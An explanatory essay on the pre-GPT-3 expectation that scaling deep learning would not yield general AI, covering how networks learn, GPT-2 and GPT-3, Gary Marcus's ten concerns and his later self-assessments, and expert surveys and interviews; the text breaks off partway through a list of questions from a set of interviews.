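# The pre-GPT-3 expectation that scaled deep learning would hit limits

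## Deep learning before GPT-3 and the expectation that it would hit limits

Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks by adjusting the strength of their connections to reduce their error on data. Between 2012 and 2020 it became the leading method in artificial intelligence, yet many of the people who knew it best predicted that it would stall. They expected larger networks, with more data and computing power, to keep getting better at tasks like recognising images and transcribing speech. But they thought scale alone would not produce general AI, a machine with something like human flexibility on unfamiliar problems. Their proposals for the missing ingredient included symbols, causal models, a separate memory and a body. Evidence on these predictions began to arrive in May 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model (a network trained to predict the next piece of text) ten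 times larger than nearly all its predecessors. Some of the weaknesses that critics had named shrank as networks grew. Others shrank only when developers combined scale with new methods, and some remain.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from many small ones, called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and "deep" refers only to the number of layers. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, also called parameters, and researchers measure its size by the number of parameters.

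Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains how a neural network learns through a standard teaching example, recognising handwritten digits. The network receives the brightness of every pixel and returns ten probabilities, one for each digit. The weights on its connections start random, so its first answers are useless. When the image is a 2, the training program strengthens the connections that raise the probability of "2" and weakens those that favour other digits. After many thousands of images, the network's answers are mostly right, including on images it has never seen.

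The rule for changing the weights is gradient descent. Write L for the error, w for one weight and η for a small step size:

new w = w − η × (∂L/∂w)

The fraction is the gradient, which measures how fast the error rises as the weight rises. Suppose a network only multiplies its input by a single weight. The input is 2, the right answer is 10 and the weight starts at 3, so the output is 6 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. With a step size of 0.05, the weight moves to 3.8, the output rises to 7.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. Repeating this step moves the weight closer to 5, where the error is zero.

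Real networks have millions of weights, and a weight in a middle layer affects the error only through the layers after it. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986, deals with this by computing the gradients for the last layer first. It then uses the chain rule of calculus to get the gradients for the layer before, and so on back to the input.

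Training needs a source of error to reduce, and researchers get one in different ways. In supervised learning, people supply the correct answers, for example by labeling an image as a 2. In self-supervised learning, the answers come from the data. Researchers hide the last word of "the cat sat on the mat", have the network predict it, and compare the prediction with the actual word. In talks around 2016, researchers called this unsupervised or predictive learning. In reinforcement learning, the network gets no correct answers, only what *Recent Advances in Deep Learning* (Minar and Naher, 2018) describes as reward and punishment. A program playing the brick-breaking video game Breakout tries joystick movements, and training makes the ones that led to points more likely.

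### From ImageNet to GPT-2

The deep learning boom dates from a 2012 competition that used images from ImageNet. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had built this collection of 14 million labelled images, paying online workers so that three people looked at each one. The contest used 1.4 million of them, in 1,000 categories. Hinton's team at the University of Toronto entered a deep network, AlexNet, whose five best guesses included the right label 85 percent of the time, ten percentage points better than the previous year's winner. AlexNet's design was similar to that of networks Yann LeCun had built in the 1990s to read the digits on cheques, but it was much larger. According to Understanding AI, it had 60 million parameters, while a LeCun network from 1998 had 60,000, and training it required graphics chips made for video games.

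Deep learning became prominent through scale, so the later doubts about scale are a little surprising. But AlexNet's success depended just as much on labeled data, which costs money to produce.

In 2015 DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, reported a system that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and matched or beat human experts on many of them. It used the same settings for every game but trained a new network for each one. The following year DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. AlphaGo combined its neural networks with a search through possible moves, so it was already a hybrid system rather than deep learning alone.

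The typical system of 2017 was more modest than either and learned one task from labelled data. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, described the standard recipe: collect examples of correct behaviour on a task, train a system to imitate them, and test it on further examples from the same source. They called the results "narrow experts". The critics were writing about systems of this kind. In *Deep Learning*, the New York University psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) defined the method, as people mainly used it, as a statistical technique for classifying patterns. He mentioned generative uses, the line of work that led to GPT-3, only in a footnote, as less popular and outside his scope.

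Before 2017, the usual tool for text was the recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary that tends to lose the opening of a long passage. That year a team at Google introduced the transformer, in which each word can draw directly on the other words in view through a mechanism called attention. It processes a whole passage at once during training, which suits graphics chips. Google's BERT, a 2018 transformer with about 340 million parameters, learned by filling in words blanked out of ordinary text. Engineers then trained it further for each task, a step called fine-tuning. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, fine-tuning still required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task.

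OpenAI's GPT-2, of February 2019, dropped the second step. It was a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, and its only training was to predict the next word across 8 million web pages. In symbols, such a model splits the probability of a text into a chain of predictions:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Radford and colleagues reasoned that predicting the next word could teach a model more than fluent prose, because ordinary text is full of tasks with their solutions attached. For example, when a page quotes a French phrase and then explains it in English, a model that can translate the phrase will predict the explanation better, so a big enough model should learn to translate. They gave GPT-2 a document followed by questions about it, and on a standard test of this kind it equalled or beat three of four baseline systems without using the test's 127,000 training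 examples.

GPT-2 was still far from good. Specialised systems scored far higher on the same test, and OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed failures that included repetitive text and descriptions of fires burning under water. But the team trained four sizes of the model, and the larger ones generally did better.

### What the critics expected

The expectation was that deep learning worked and would stay useful, but that increasing the size of networks, their data and their computation while keeping the basic method would not produce general AI without at least one new idea. This was compatible with believing that neural networks would be a large part of the eventual answer, and two of the people who voiced it, LeCun and Hinton, had spent their careers on neural networks.

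This expectation is easy to confuse with the claims that AI is impossible and that researchers should give up on neural networks. Marcus rejected both. He hoped for machines that would automate scientific discovery, and worried that the field would get stuck before it reached them. He called deep learning "one tool among many" and wanted researchers to supplement it.

Hinton came closest to asking for a fresh start. "My view is throw it all away and start again," he said of backpropagation in September 2017, as quoted in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017). This was drastic, since literally all of deep learning is based on backpropagation, according to a psychologist interviewed by MIT Technology Review. Other scientists at the same conference disagreed with him. But Hinton was objecting to the training procedure, and that same autumn he and two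 colleagues published a new type of neural network.

François Chollet, the Google engineer behind the Keras software library, stated the expectation in a testable form in *The limitations of deep learning*, published on The Keras Blog in July 2017. He wrote that even with hundreds of thousands or millions of product descriptions, each paired with the source code engineers had written to meet it, no one could train a deep learning model to read a new description and produce the code.

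### GPT-3

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Brown and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. About 60 percent of these came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, which the team filtered from 45 terabytes of compressed text down to 570 gigabytes. The rest came from pages that Reddit users linked to and recommended, two collections of books, and Wikipedia. The team also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, to isolate the effect of size.

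GPT-3's most important result was in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt without any change to the network's weights. For example, a user can write an instruction to translate English into French, add a few English words with their French equivalents, and end with an untranslated English word. The model then supplies the French for that word because it is the most likely continuation. Brown and colleagues called the setting few-shot when the prompt held several worked examples (typically 10 to 100), one-shot when it held one, and zero-shot when it held only the instruction. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent zero-shot, 68.0 percent one-shot and 71.2 percent few-shot. Its few-shot score beat those of systems fine-tuned for the test, including one that could look up information.

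GPT-3 could also use an invented word in a sentence when given its definition. The prompt included an example with a different invented word, then defined a "Gigamuru" as a Japanese musical instrument. GPT-3 wrote about a Gigamuru that the narrator had received from an uncle and loved to play at home. Two years earlier, Marcus had written that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition.

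Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learns a task from scratch when given a prompt or recognises one from its training. They thought the answer depended on the task, since the model must have learned to translate during training, but its use of made-up words looked more like new learning. GPT-3 also did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another, and it struggled with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

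The paper appeared on 28 May 2020 and drew little attention at first. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), recalled "remarkably little interest from researchers". According to an early trade-press headline, one of several that Dale (2020) collected in *GPT-3*, the model hinted at the limits of language models. Then in June and July OpenAI let outsiders try it, and examples flooded social media. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* quoted a developer who said it felt "like seeing the future", though the headline also called the model "completely mindless". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that the hype was "way too much". Dale mentions that people got GPT-3 to write code for web pages from requirements in plain English. This was a much smaller version of the task Chollet had placed out of reach,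 which was to produce a software product.

Specialists were split as well. One anonymous NeurIPS referee for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) called the ability to do tasks without fine-tuning "unforeseen" and wanted the paper to win the conference's top award. Another found the gains unsurprising, given the extra data and computing power, and complained that the paper lacked scientific contributions. Both recommended publication. LeCun did not change his mind. In October, Boing Boing's *Facebook AI scientist has a good take on GPT-3* (2020) quoted him comparing scaling up language models to building a high-altitude aeroplane to reach the moon.

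### Why GPT-3 divides the predictions

GPT-3 is close to a clean experiment on scale. Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's design except for a change to the attention pattern in some layers, doubled the length of text the model could take in, and otherwise just scaled up the model and its training data. When GPT-3 does something that GPT-2 could not, size and data are the obvious explanation. It is harder to tell how much scale contributed to later systems, because their developers also added reinforcement learning, images, tools and training on human judgements.

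One forecast failed almost immediately. In April 2020 Yonatan Bisk and colleagues noted that doubling the size of the best models had recently brought a gain of only 1.5 percent on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3, ten times the size of the larger of those models, scored 76 percent with no examples, eight points above the record, and 86.4 percent with some. A fair number of the test passages were also in its training data, but excluding them from the test changed the score by less than half a point. Branwen, who was far more optimistic about scaling, had also wrongly expected the returns to be tailing off by about 100 billion parameters.

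None of this refuted the general expectation, and the people who built GPT-3 shared much of it. "Scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits," Brown and colleagues wrote, and they expected that a different approach would be needed as well. They suggested learning goals from people, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and adding images. The dividing line therefore separates forecasts by what the forecasters could have known, not by whether they believed in scaling.

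People writing before GPT-3 did not all have the same evidence available. Anyone writing after February 2019 could have seen GPT-2 translate and summarise, though badly, without training for either task. Chollet, writing in the summer of 2017, and Marcus, writing that winter, had no such system to examine.

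## What counts as a predicted limit

A claim like Chollet's, that deep learning could not turn a product description into working software, can mean four different things:

1. No existing deep learning system can do it.
2. Deep learning needs an added ingredient to do it, such as explicit symbols or a search through possible programs.
3. Deep learning could do it, but only with more data or computing power than anyone can afford.
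4. No neural network will ever do it.

People on both sides often ran these together, which matters because different evidence would refute each one.

A claim about current systems covers only the systems that exist when the critic makes it, so a better system two years later doesn't refute it. A critic could therefore be right about current systems every year for a decade without having predicted anything.

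A claim that deep learning lacks an ingredient needed for a task makes a prediction, because a larger network could prove it wrong by doing the task with the same basic method and without that ingredient. Failures by existing networks support the claim only weakly, since the next network might succeed. The claim would have better support if a weakness persisted as networks grew and then disappeared when researchers added the ingredient.

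A claim that scaling will take too many resources needs a number, or at least a rate of growth. In a 2017 passage that Marcus quotes, Hinton and two colleagues made such a claim about convolutional networks, then the usual design for images. These networks recognise an object wherever it sits in the picture. To handle other kinds of change, such as a new viewpoint, Hinton and his colleagues argued that either the number of feature detectors or the size of the labelled training set had to grow exponentially with the number of kinds. If each kind of change has ten settings, one kind takes ten detectors, three take a thousand and six take a million. To refute this, someone would have to show that the requirement grows more slowly, or that computers have become cheap enough for it not to matter.

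No number of failures can prove that neural networks will never do something, so the claim has to rest on an argument, and a single working example would refute it. In *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, a commentary on Marcus that appeared about seven months after GPT-3, Tsimenidis (2020) argued that extrapolation by machines is impossible because networks learn from finite data and the world is open-ended. More data, on this view, only widens the range of familiar cases and never covers the unfamiliar ones. But people also learn from finite experience and often cope with new situations, so finite data can't be the whole obstacle.

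### Marcus's ten concerns

Marcus's *Deep Learning* (January 2018) is a useful test case because it lists ten weaknesses and Marcus has kept assessing his own record since. Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far". Read literally, those nine are claims about current systems, but the text under some of them goes further. The table sorts the claims by the text under each heading.

| Concern about deep learning | What Marcus pointed to | Kind of claim |
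|---|---|---|
| Data hungry | It needs thousands to billions of examples and cannot learn from a definition | Current systems; cost |
| Shallow, with little transfer | An Atari-playing system failed when the paddle's height changed | Current systems |
| No natural way to handle hierarchy | Networks treat a sentence as a flat string of words | Missing ingredient |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | Systems do badly when a text only implies the answer | Current systems |
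| Not transparent enough | Millions of weights carry no labels that people can read | Current systems |
| Poorly integrated with prior knowledge | Networks learn about falling towers from pixels, without Newton's laws | Missing ingredient |
| Cannot inherently tell causes from correlations | Networks have no built-in representation of a cause | Missing ingredient |
| Presumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends missed the peak of the 2013 flu season | Missing ingredient (unnamed) |
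| Answers not fully trustworthy | Small alterations fool image classifiers | Current systems |
| Hard to engineer with | Nobody can guarantee performance on new kinds of data | Current systems |

Of Marcus's ten concerns, only the one about a stable world lacks "thus far" in its heading. He based it on the logic of the method, though he said only that it "may be problematic". None of the ten is a claim that neural networks will never do something. He even granted that with infinite data and computing power "there might be little need for any other technique", so his overall position is partly about how much data and computing power deep learning needs.

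Besides listing deep learning's problems, Marcus concluded that other techniques must supplement it if the field is to reach general AI. Without that conclusion, later systems could have made most of the list out of date but could not have refuted it. He based the conclusion on the difference between interpolation, which means handling cases between the training examples, and extrapolation, which means handling cases beyond them. He thought that many of the problems on his list, including the need for large amounts of data and the poor transfer, came from a failure to extrapolate. He had seen this failure in small networks in 1997, and other researchers were still finding it in 2017, so he took it to be a property of the method.

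Twenty years of the same failure is decent evidence, but every network in that record was far smaller than GPT-3. One way around the problem is to train on so much material that few cases fall outside it. Marcus mentioned a modest version, adding altered copies of the training examples, and thought it more useful for images than for language. GPT-3's builders then broadened the training data for language, using text from across the web. Whether that solves the problem of extrapolation or avoids it is debatable, but the difference may not matter much to a user who wants a paragraph translated.

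Marcus recommended unsupervised learning, hybrid systems, more insight from cognitive and developmental psychology, and harder challenges. An engineer could add only the first two to a network. He saw psychology as a source of ideas, for example about how infants represent space, time and objects. The challenges were tests, such as answering open-ended questions about any video or having a robot assemble IKEA shelves from the instructions.

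Marcus doubted that training without labels, the kind later used for GPT-3, would fix the weaknesses on his list. LeCun had proposed training networks to predict the next frame of a video. Marcus called that useful but expected the resulting systems to need just as much data and to be no better at open-ended inference. He was interested in a different kind of unsupervised learning, the kind children do when they set themselves a task, as his daughter did when she climbed through the gap in the back of a chair.

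His more distinctive proposal was a hybrid system that would use deep learning for perception and symbols for inference and abstraction. He illustrated the appeal of symbols with the equation f = ma, which gives the right force for any mass and acceleration, including values nobody has tried.

### What "scaling alone" means

It is hard to judge these predictions by today's leading systems because developers have added much to the scaled network, including reinforcement learning, search, tools and long written reasoning before each answer. These additions can be read as evidence that scaling alone was not enough, as critics predicted, or as more scaling.

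Writers have counted new techniques both as a form of scaling and as evidence that scaling alone was not enough. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers of progress: pretraining (the initial training on text), reinforcement learning, test-time compute (more computation spent on each answer) and agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools over many steps). He was proud of having called agents "the next stage of scaling". Marcus, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* (February 2025), drew the opposite lesson from test-time compute, arguing that developers had needed a new technique, as he had said they would.

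The disagreement is partly about what "scaling" means. Marcus, in *CONFIRMED* (2024), defined it as adding data and computing power "without making fundamental architectural changes". Reinforcement learning fits that definition because it doesn't change the network's architecture. But if scaling means keeping the basic method, reinforcement learning is an addition, because the network learns from rewards as well as from predicting the next word.

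The answer also depends on what the critic was criticising. Marcus's 2018 paper was about deep learning in general, and one of its main examples was DeepMind's Atari system, which learned by reinforcement. So reinforcement learning can hardly be the supplement the paper called for. He later criticised something narrower, "pure" language models that learn only by predicting text, and reinforcement learning is a new addition to those.

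"Neurosymbolic", the usual word for hybrid systems, is also vague. De Smet and De Raedt (2025) point out in *Defining neurosymbolic AI* that the field has no generally accepted formal definition of the term, and an earlier classification listed six types of integration, some much looser than others. They prefer a strict reading, which requires a principled combination of neural learning with symbolic knowledge and logical reasoning. On a loose reading, a language model that uses a calculator might qualify.

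Three questions help to keep these disputes apart:

1. Did the weakness go away?
2. Did scale alone remove it?
3. If developers added something, was it the ingredient that the critic had named?

A critic's claim that deep learning lacked a particular ingredient was wrong if scale alone removed the weakness, and right if adding that ingredient removed it. Often, developers had to add something other than what the critic had asked for, in which case the critic was right that scale was not enough but wrong about what was needed.

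One example is Marcus's complaint that deep learning could not learn from a definition. GPT-3's use of invented words showed that this weakness had at least shrunk, without anyone adding symbolic components. Scale accounts for most of the improvement over GPT-2, but not for all of the difference from the labelled-data classifiers Marcus had in mind, because those also had a different training task.

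### How Marcus has scored himself

In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus argued that scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data or computation, were observations that might stop holding. He also argued that predicting words better was not the same as understanding. That year he offered a bet that if GPT-4 was basically GPT-3's architecture with more data, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis could find many reasoning failures in it within a day.

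The blogger Scott Alexander turned down the bet because he expected the same thing. His reply, Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, argued that today's failures don't show that failures will continue. If GPT-2 could solve 20 percent of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 could solve 40 percent, why shouldn't some later model solve all of them? He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3. Nobody would conclude from the child's wrong answers that the child was missing an ingredient.

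Alexander gave separate odds for claims that others tended to merge. He put 90 percent on the first widely accepted general AI descending from the deep learning behind GPT-3, 66 percent on this happening without a deliberate shift to neurosymbolic methods, and 40 percent on it happening without any further paradigm shift. So although he defended scaling, he thought it more likely than not that general AI would need another paradigm shift.

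Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor acknowledged in Normal Tech's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* (2022) that deep learning researchers had proved sceptics wrong before, but thought those successes were little guide to problems of a different kind. Image recognition has clear right answers, and success at it does not make crime or job performance easy to predict. In car financing, a team of data scientists struggled even to define what their model should predict.

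Two years after the essay, Marcus went through his claims one by one in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* and marked most of them "still true". Many would be hard to prove false. The claim that current systems often make stupid errors holds as long as they make an embarrassing number of them, and the claim that scaling laws might not hold forever is very hard to refute because it is only about a possibility. Marcus was more careful about his boldest claim, that deep learning would turn out to be only a tiny part of trustworthy AI, and marked it as open.

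By February 2025 Marcus had gone further, counting DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as a win for neurosymbolic AI because it used a "rule-based reward system" to check some kinds of answers. That is a stretch, since the rules supplied rewards during training, much as an Atari game's program supplies points, and in 2018 he had used the Atari system to illustrate the limits of deep learning. He did admit that the 2022 essay had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports, might work.

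Critics complained that Marcus was also wrong about what current systems could do. A LessWrong post from the same month was titled *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*. Showing that AI can already do something is the only way to refute a claim that current systems can't. A commenter parodied Marcus as conceding that AI has solved five of six Millennium Prize Problems, then insisting that the last one needs a new approach because deep learning has hit a wall.

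Marcus has come to describe his own position in stronger terms. In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* (December 2025), he recalled having said repeatedly that scaled-up language models "would never be reliable enough". His 2018 paper was more cautious, using "thus far" nine times.

*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, published by davegoldblatt in March 2026, used Claude and ChatGPT to score 2,218 claims from 474 of Marcus's posts. It found that he was right more often than wrong where the evidence could be checked, and that he did best on specific, technical criticisms. All the posts date from May 2022 or later, so the count doesn't cover his forecasts from before GPT-3. Specific criticisms also tend to be about current systems, which take the least foresight to get right.

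The following month Marcus made his strongest claim of vindication, after source code leaked from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The code included a 3,167-line file of hand-written if-then rules. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. The leak shows that the product is more than a language model, but Marcus didn't test which part made it better. That would require running the same rules with a weaker network, and the same network with simpler rules.

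In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". He gave much of the credit to Alpöge's months of guidance and to two symbolic resources: Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and mathlib, its library of over two million lines of mathematics. He compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov and doubted that the success would carry over to fields like medicine, where no such checker exists. As far as he could tell, current AI could not have found the proof on its own, which is again a claim about current systems.

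## What surveys and interviews of researchers recorded

Marcus, Chollet and LeCun were prominent, but their views may not have been typical of the field. It is hard to tell whether most researchers agreed with them, because none of the three pre-GPT-3 expert surveys discussed here included a question about whether scaling up deep learning would be enough. Most of the questions were about when machines would match people. The answers make it fairly likely that most researchers thought scale alone would not produce general AI, but they don't support the stronger claim that most expected deep learning to stall soon.

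### Which approaches experts favoured in 2012 and 2013

The oldest of the three surveys came closest to asking about methods. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Starting in November 2012, a few weeks after AlexNet's win, they sent a questionnaire to about 550 people, and 170 (31 percent) replied. Müller and Bostrom acknowledge in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the groups surveyed were very different. Attendees of two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, another name for general AI), who were committed to that goal, sent 72 of the replies. Only 29 came from the hundred most-cited authors in AI.

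The first question was which research approaches "might contribute the most" to HLMI. Respondents could choose any number from a list of 17.

| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine several mental abilities in one system | 42.0% |
| Algorithms taken from brain research | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
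| Systems with a body | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knew of yet | 32.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |

Someone who believed in scaling neural networks would presumably have ticked networks, hardware and datasets. Only 35.5 percent ticked datasets, so at most that share ticked all three, and some of them probably ticked cognitive science too. Believers in scale alone were therefore very likely a minority in this sample. But two thirds of respondents did not tick the box for unknown methods. The typical expert seems to have expected HLMI to draw on several existing lines of research, which is close to what Marcus recommended five years later.

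The answers to this question don't support a much stronger conclusion. Müller and Bostrom included it partly to get people thinking before they gave a date, and they wrote that the particular options were "not of much significance". Some people also seem to have answered carelessly. About 30 ticked the statement that no method will ever contribute to HLMI, yet only seven said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50 percent. In 2012 hardly anyone had seen what deep learning could do, so the answers are a baseline for later opinion but weak evidence of what researchers thought once the boom was under way.

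### Why forecast dates reveal little about methods

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning. They contacted all 1,634, and 352 (21 percent) responded. The survey ran in May and June 2016, shortly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Respondents had fewer citations and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1) than a sample of those who did not respond. This may not matter much, because neither seniority nor citations predicted the dates people gave.

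This survey used a stricter definition of HLMI, under which unaided machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50 percent chance within 45. Other respondents forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance within 122 years. The 77-year gap between the two forecasts is inconsistent, because machines that can do every task can also do every job.

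Smaller changes in wording also affected the answers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the fuller write-up of the same survey, reports a median of 40 years among respondents asked when HLMI would become as likely as not. Those asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30 percent. Answers differed even more by where respondents had been undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America.

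A researcher who gave a forecast of 45 years may have thought that important ideas were missing, or that existing methods only needed much cheaper computers. Müller and Bostrom looked for a link between the approaches people favoured and the dates they gave, and found none worth reporting. Late forecasts also predate deep learning. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 41 percent of 123 voters said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said it would take more than 50 years.

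Researchers surveyed in 2016 also mostly thought that progress had sped up. Grace and colleagues asked them whether it had been faster in the first or the second half of their careers, and 67 percent chose the second half while 10 percent chose the first. The median career was six years long, so these answers largely reflected the deep learning boom. The combined forecasts also gave 20 of 32 specific milestones at least an even chance of being reached within ten years. Someone could hold these views and still think general AI needs a new idea, but one would hardly expect them from people who thought progress was about to stall.

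### Hardware against algorithms

The 2016 survey also included a less familiar question that bears more directly on scale. It asked respondents to estimate how much less progress AI research would have made if one input had been scarcer over the previous decade. Each respondent saw three of the question's five versions.

| Imagined change over the past decade | Answers | Median loss of progress |
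|---|---|---|
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 64 | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 59 | 50% |
| Half as much effort on training datasets | 71 | 40% |
| Half as much funding | 68 | 40% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 71 | 30% |

The median researcher estimated that progress would have been 50 percent lower if hardware costs had fallen 5-fold instead of 20-fold. That is a high estimate, close to the 46 percent loss that would result if progress depended only on hardware and each halving of its cost brought the same gain. Under those assumptions, a 5-fold fall would give log 5 / log 20, or about 54 percent, of the progress from a 20-fold fall.

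But the median for algorithms was also 50 percent, and hardware and algorithms can't each explain everything. The two answers are compatible if the inputs multiply, so that halving either one halves the result. In that case, neither cheap hardware nor new ideas would be worth much without the other. Respondents may also have answered half just because the question said "half as much." The samples are small, and the question was about the past decade, whereas the critics were making claims about the next one. Still, these answers are poor evidence for the common story that researchers before GPT-3 failed to see how much computation mattered.

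For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people about the future of AI. In the summer of 2018 they approached people at random at three AI conferences, two in Stockholm and one in Prague, and collected 406 email addresses. They received 164 complete responses, a rate of 40.4 percent. One question was how much faster AI would progress if every researcher had unlimited computational resources, and 51.2 percent said the rate of progress would at least double.

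Gruetzemacher and colleagues correctly read this as agreement that computation helps. But the other 48.8 percent thought that unlimited computation would fail to double the rate of progress. Someone who believed that bigger networks were the main route to general AI would expect a larger effect. Those respondents must have thought something else was holding the field back, perhaps ideas or data. Marcus had granted that other techniques might hardly be needed if both data and computing power were infinite, but the survey question covered only computing power. After seeing a chart of the rapid growth in the computation behind leading AI systems, the same respondents thought that growth would probably continue for ten years.

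Another result from 2018 suggests the opposite. Respondents forecast when AI could do 90 percent of the tasks that people are paid to do, first with any collection of specialised systems and then with a single broadly capable one. The median forecasts for a 50 percent chance were 25 and 32.5 years away. That gap is smaller than one would expect if most respondents had thought that generality needed its own breakthrough. Respondents from the Prague conference, which included meetings on AGI and on combining neural networks with symbols, gave significantly earlier dates for the more demanding forecasts, so enthusiasm for other routes to general AI went along with optimism about when it would arrive.

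### What researchers thought outsiders got wrong

The 2016 survey asked 118 of its respondents how far they thought public worries about AI came from misunderstandings of AI research, and let them describe the most important misunderstandings in their own words. Seventy-four described at least one, and AI Impacts sorted the answers into categories. Thirteen answers were that people underestimate the distance to AGI at the current rate of progress, ten that people overestimate the state of the art, and nine that people underestimate how far AI is from handling open-ended tasks. Only two were that people overestimate the distance to strong AI.

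Grace (2017), who led the survey, guessed that the first three categories were one view, which she put together from the answers, and she asked AI researchers to correct her. In her paraphrase, AI does well on a few carefully specified problems but often fails on slight variations of them, and nobody knows how to make it general. Marcus published a very similar complaint about transfer a year or more later.

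The three categories add up to 32 answers, or 43 percent of the 74. The number of people was probably lower, somewhere between 13 and 32, because all the categories together add up to 102, so some answers were counted in more than one. These people also raised the point without being prompted about deep learning, and others who agreed may not have mentioned it because they were thinking of something else, such as killer robots in films. The answers therefore show that the view was common in the field, but not how common.

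### The interviews

In *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) published conversations from February to August 2018 with 23 of the best-known people in AI. Seven of them had helped to build deep learning: Hinton, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li, Jeff Dean and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Ford described most of the others as agnostics or critics, who admired what deep learning had done but saw it as "one tool in the toolbox" and thought that further progress would require ideas from other parts of AI. He included Marcus in this group, along with the language researcher Barbara Grosz, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum and Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on probability in AI.

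This is Ford's rough division and should not be treated as a vote. The 16 people outside the deep learning group include Bostrom, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Bryan Johnson, who founded a brain-interface company. Ford did not choose them for their opinions on neural networks. The seven insiders can't all count as believers in scale either. Hinton had recently wanted to throw backpropagation away, and LeCun thought that learning from labels was a dead end for general intelligence.

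Ford's interviewees on both sides of the deep learning debate talked about skills that AI had yet to master, such as applying knowledge from one area to another and learning without human labels, but they disagreed about how machines would acquire them. Ford recalled that some people on the deep learning side thought it was silly to engineer common sense into a machine directly, since they expected networks to learn it. Their opponents wanted to build in more structure.

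Ford also asked each person for the year in which human-level AI would have at least a 50 percent chance of existing. Five declined, and many said that an unknown number of hurdles lay ahead. The 18 answers ranged from 2029 (Kurzweil) to 2200 (the roboticist Rodney Brooks), with a mean of 2099 and a median of 2093. Four guesses fell between 2029 and 2040, and the next was 2068. The mean and median are much later than the dates from surveys of ordinary researchers. But Ford picked a mixed group and let each person interpret "human-level AI", so the difference doesn't establish that the people who knew most were the most doubtful.

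In a second set of interviews, held in 2019 and early 2020, just before GPT-3, one interviewer spoke to 25 experts about the limits of deep learning as a path to HLMI. HLMI here meant matching average adults on the mental abilities needed for economically useful work. Fifteen of the experts worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science, and the rest were philosophers, psychologists, mathematicians, neuroscientists and an engineer. The 25 experts named 40 limitations, including being fooled by deliberately altered images and lacking conscious perception. Another was difficulty forming and parsing sentences by the rules of grammar, which today's language models have overcome.

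The interviewer traced much of the disagreement to five questions that optimists and pessimists answered differently:

- Do neural networks form abstract concepts?
- Does their success on new test data show that they generalise in the way that matters?
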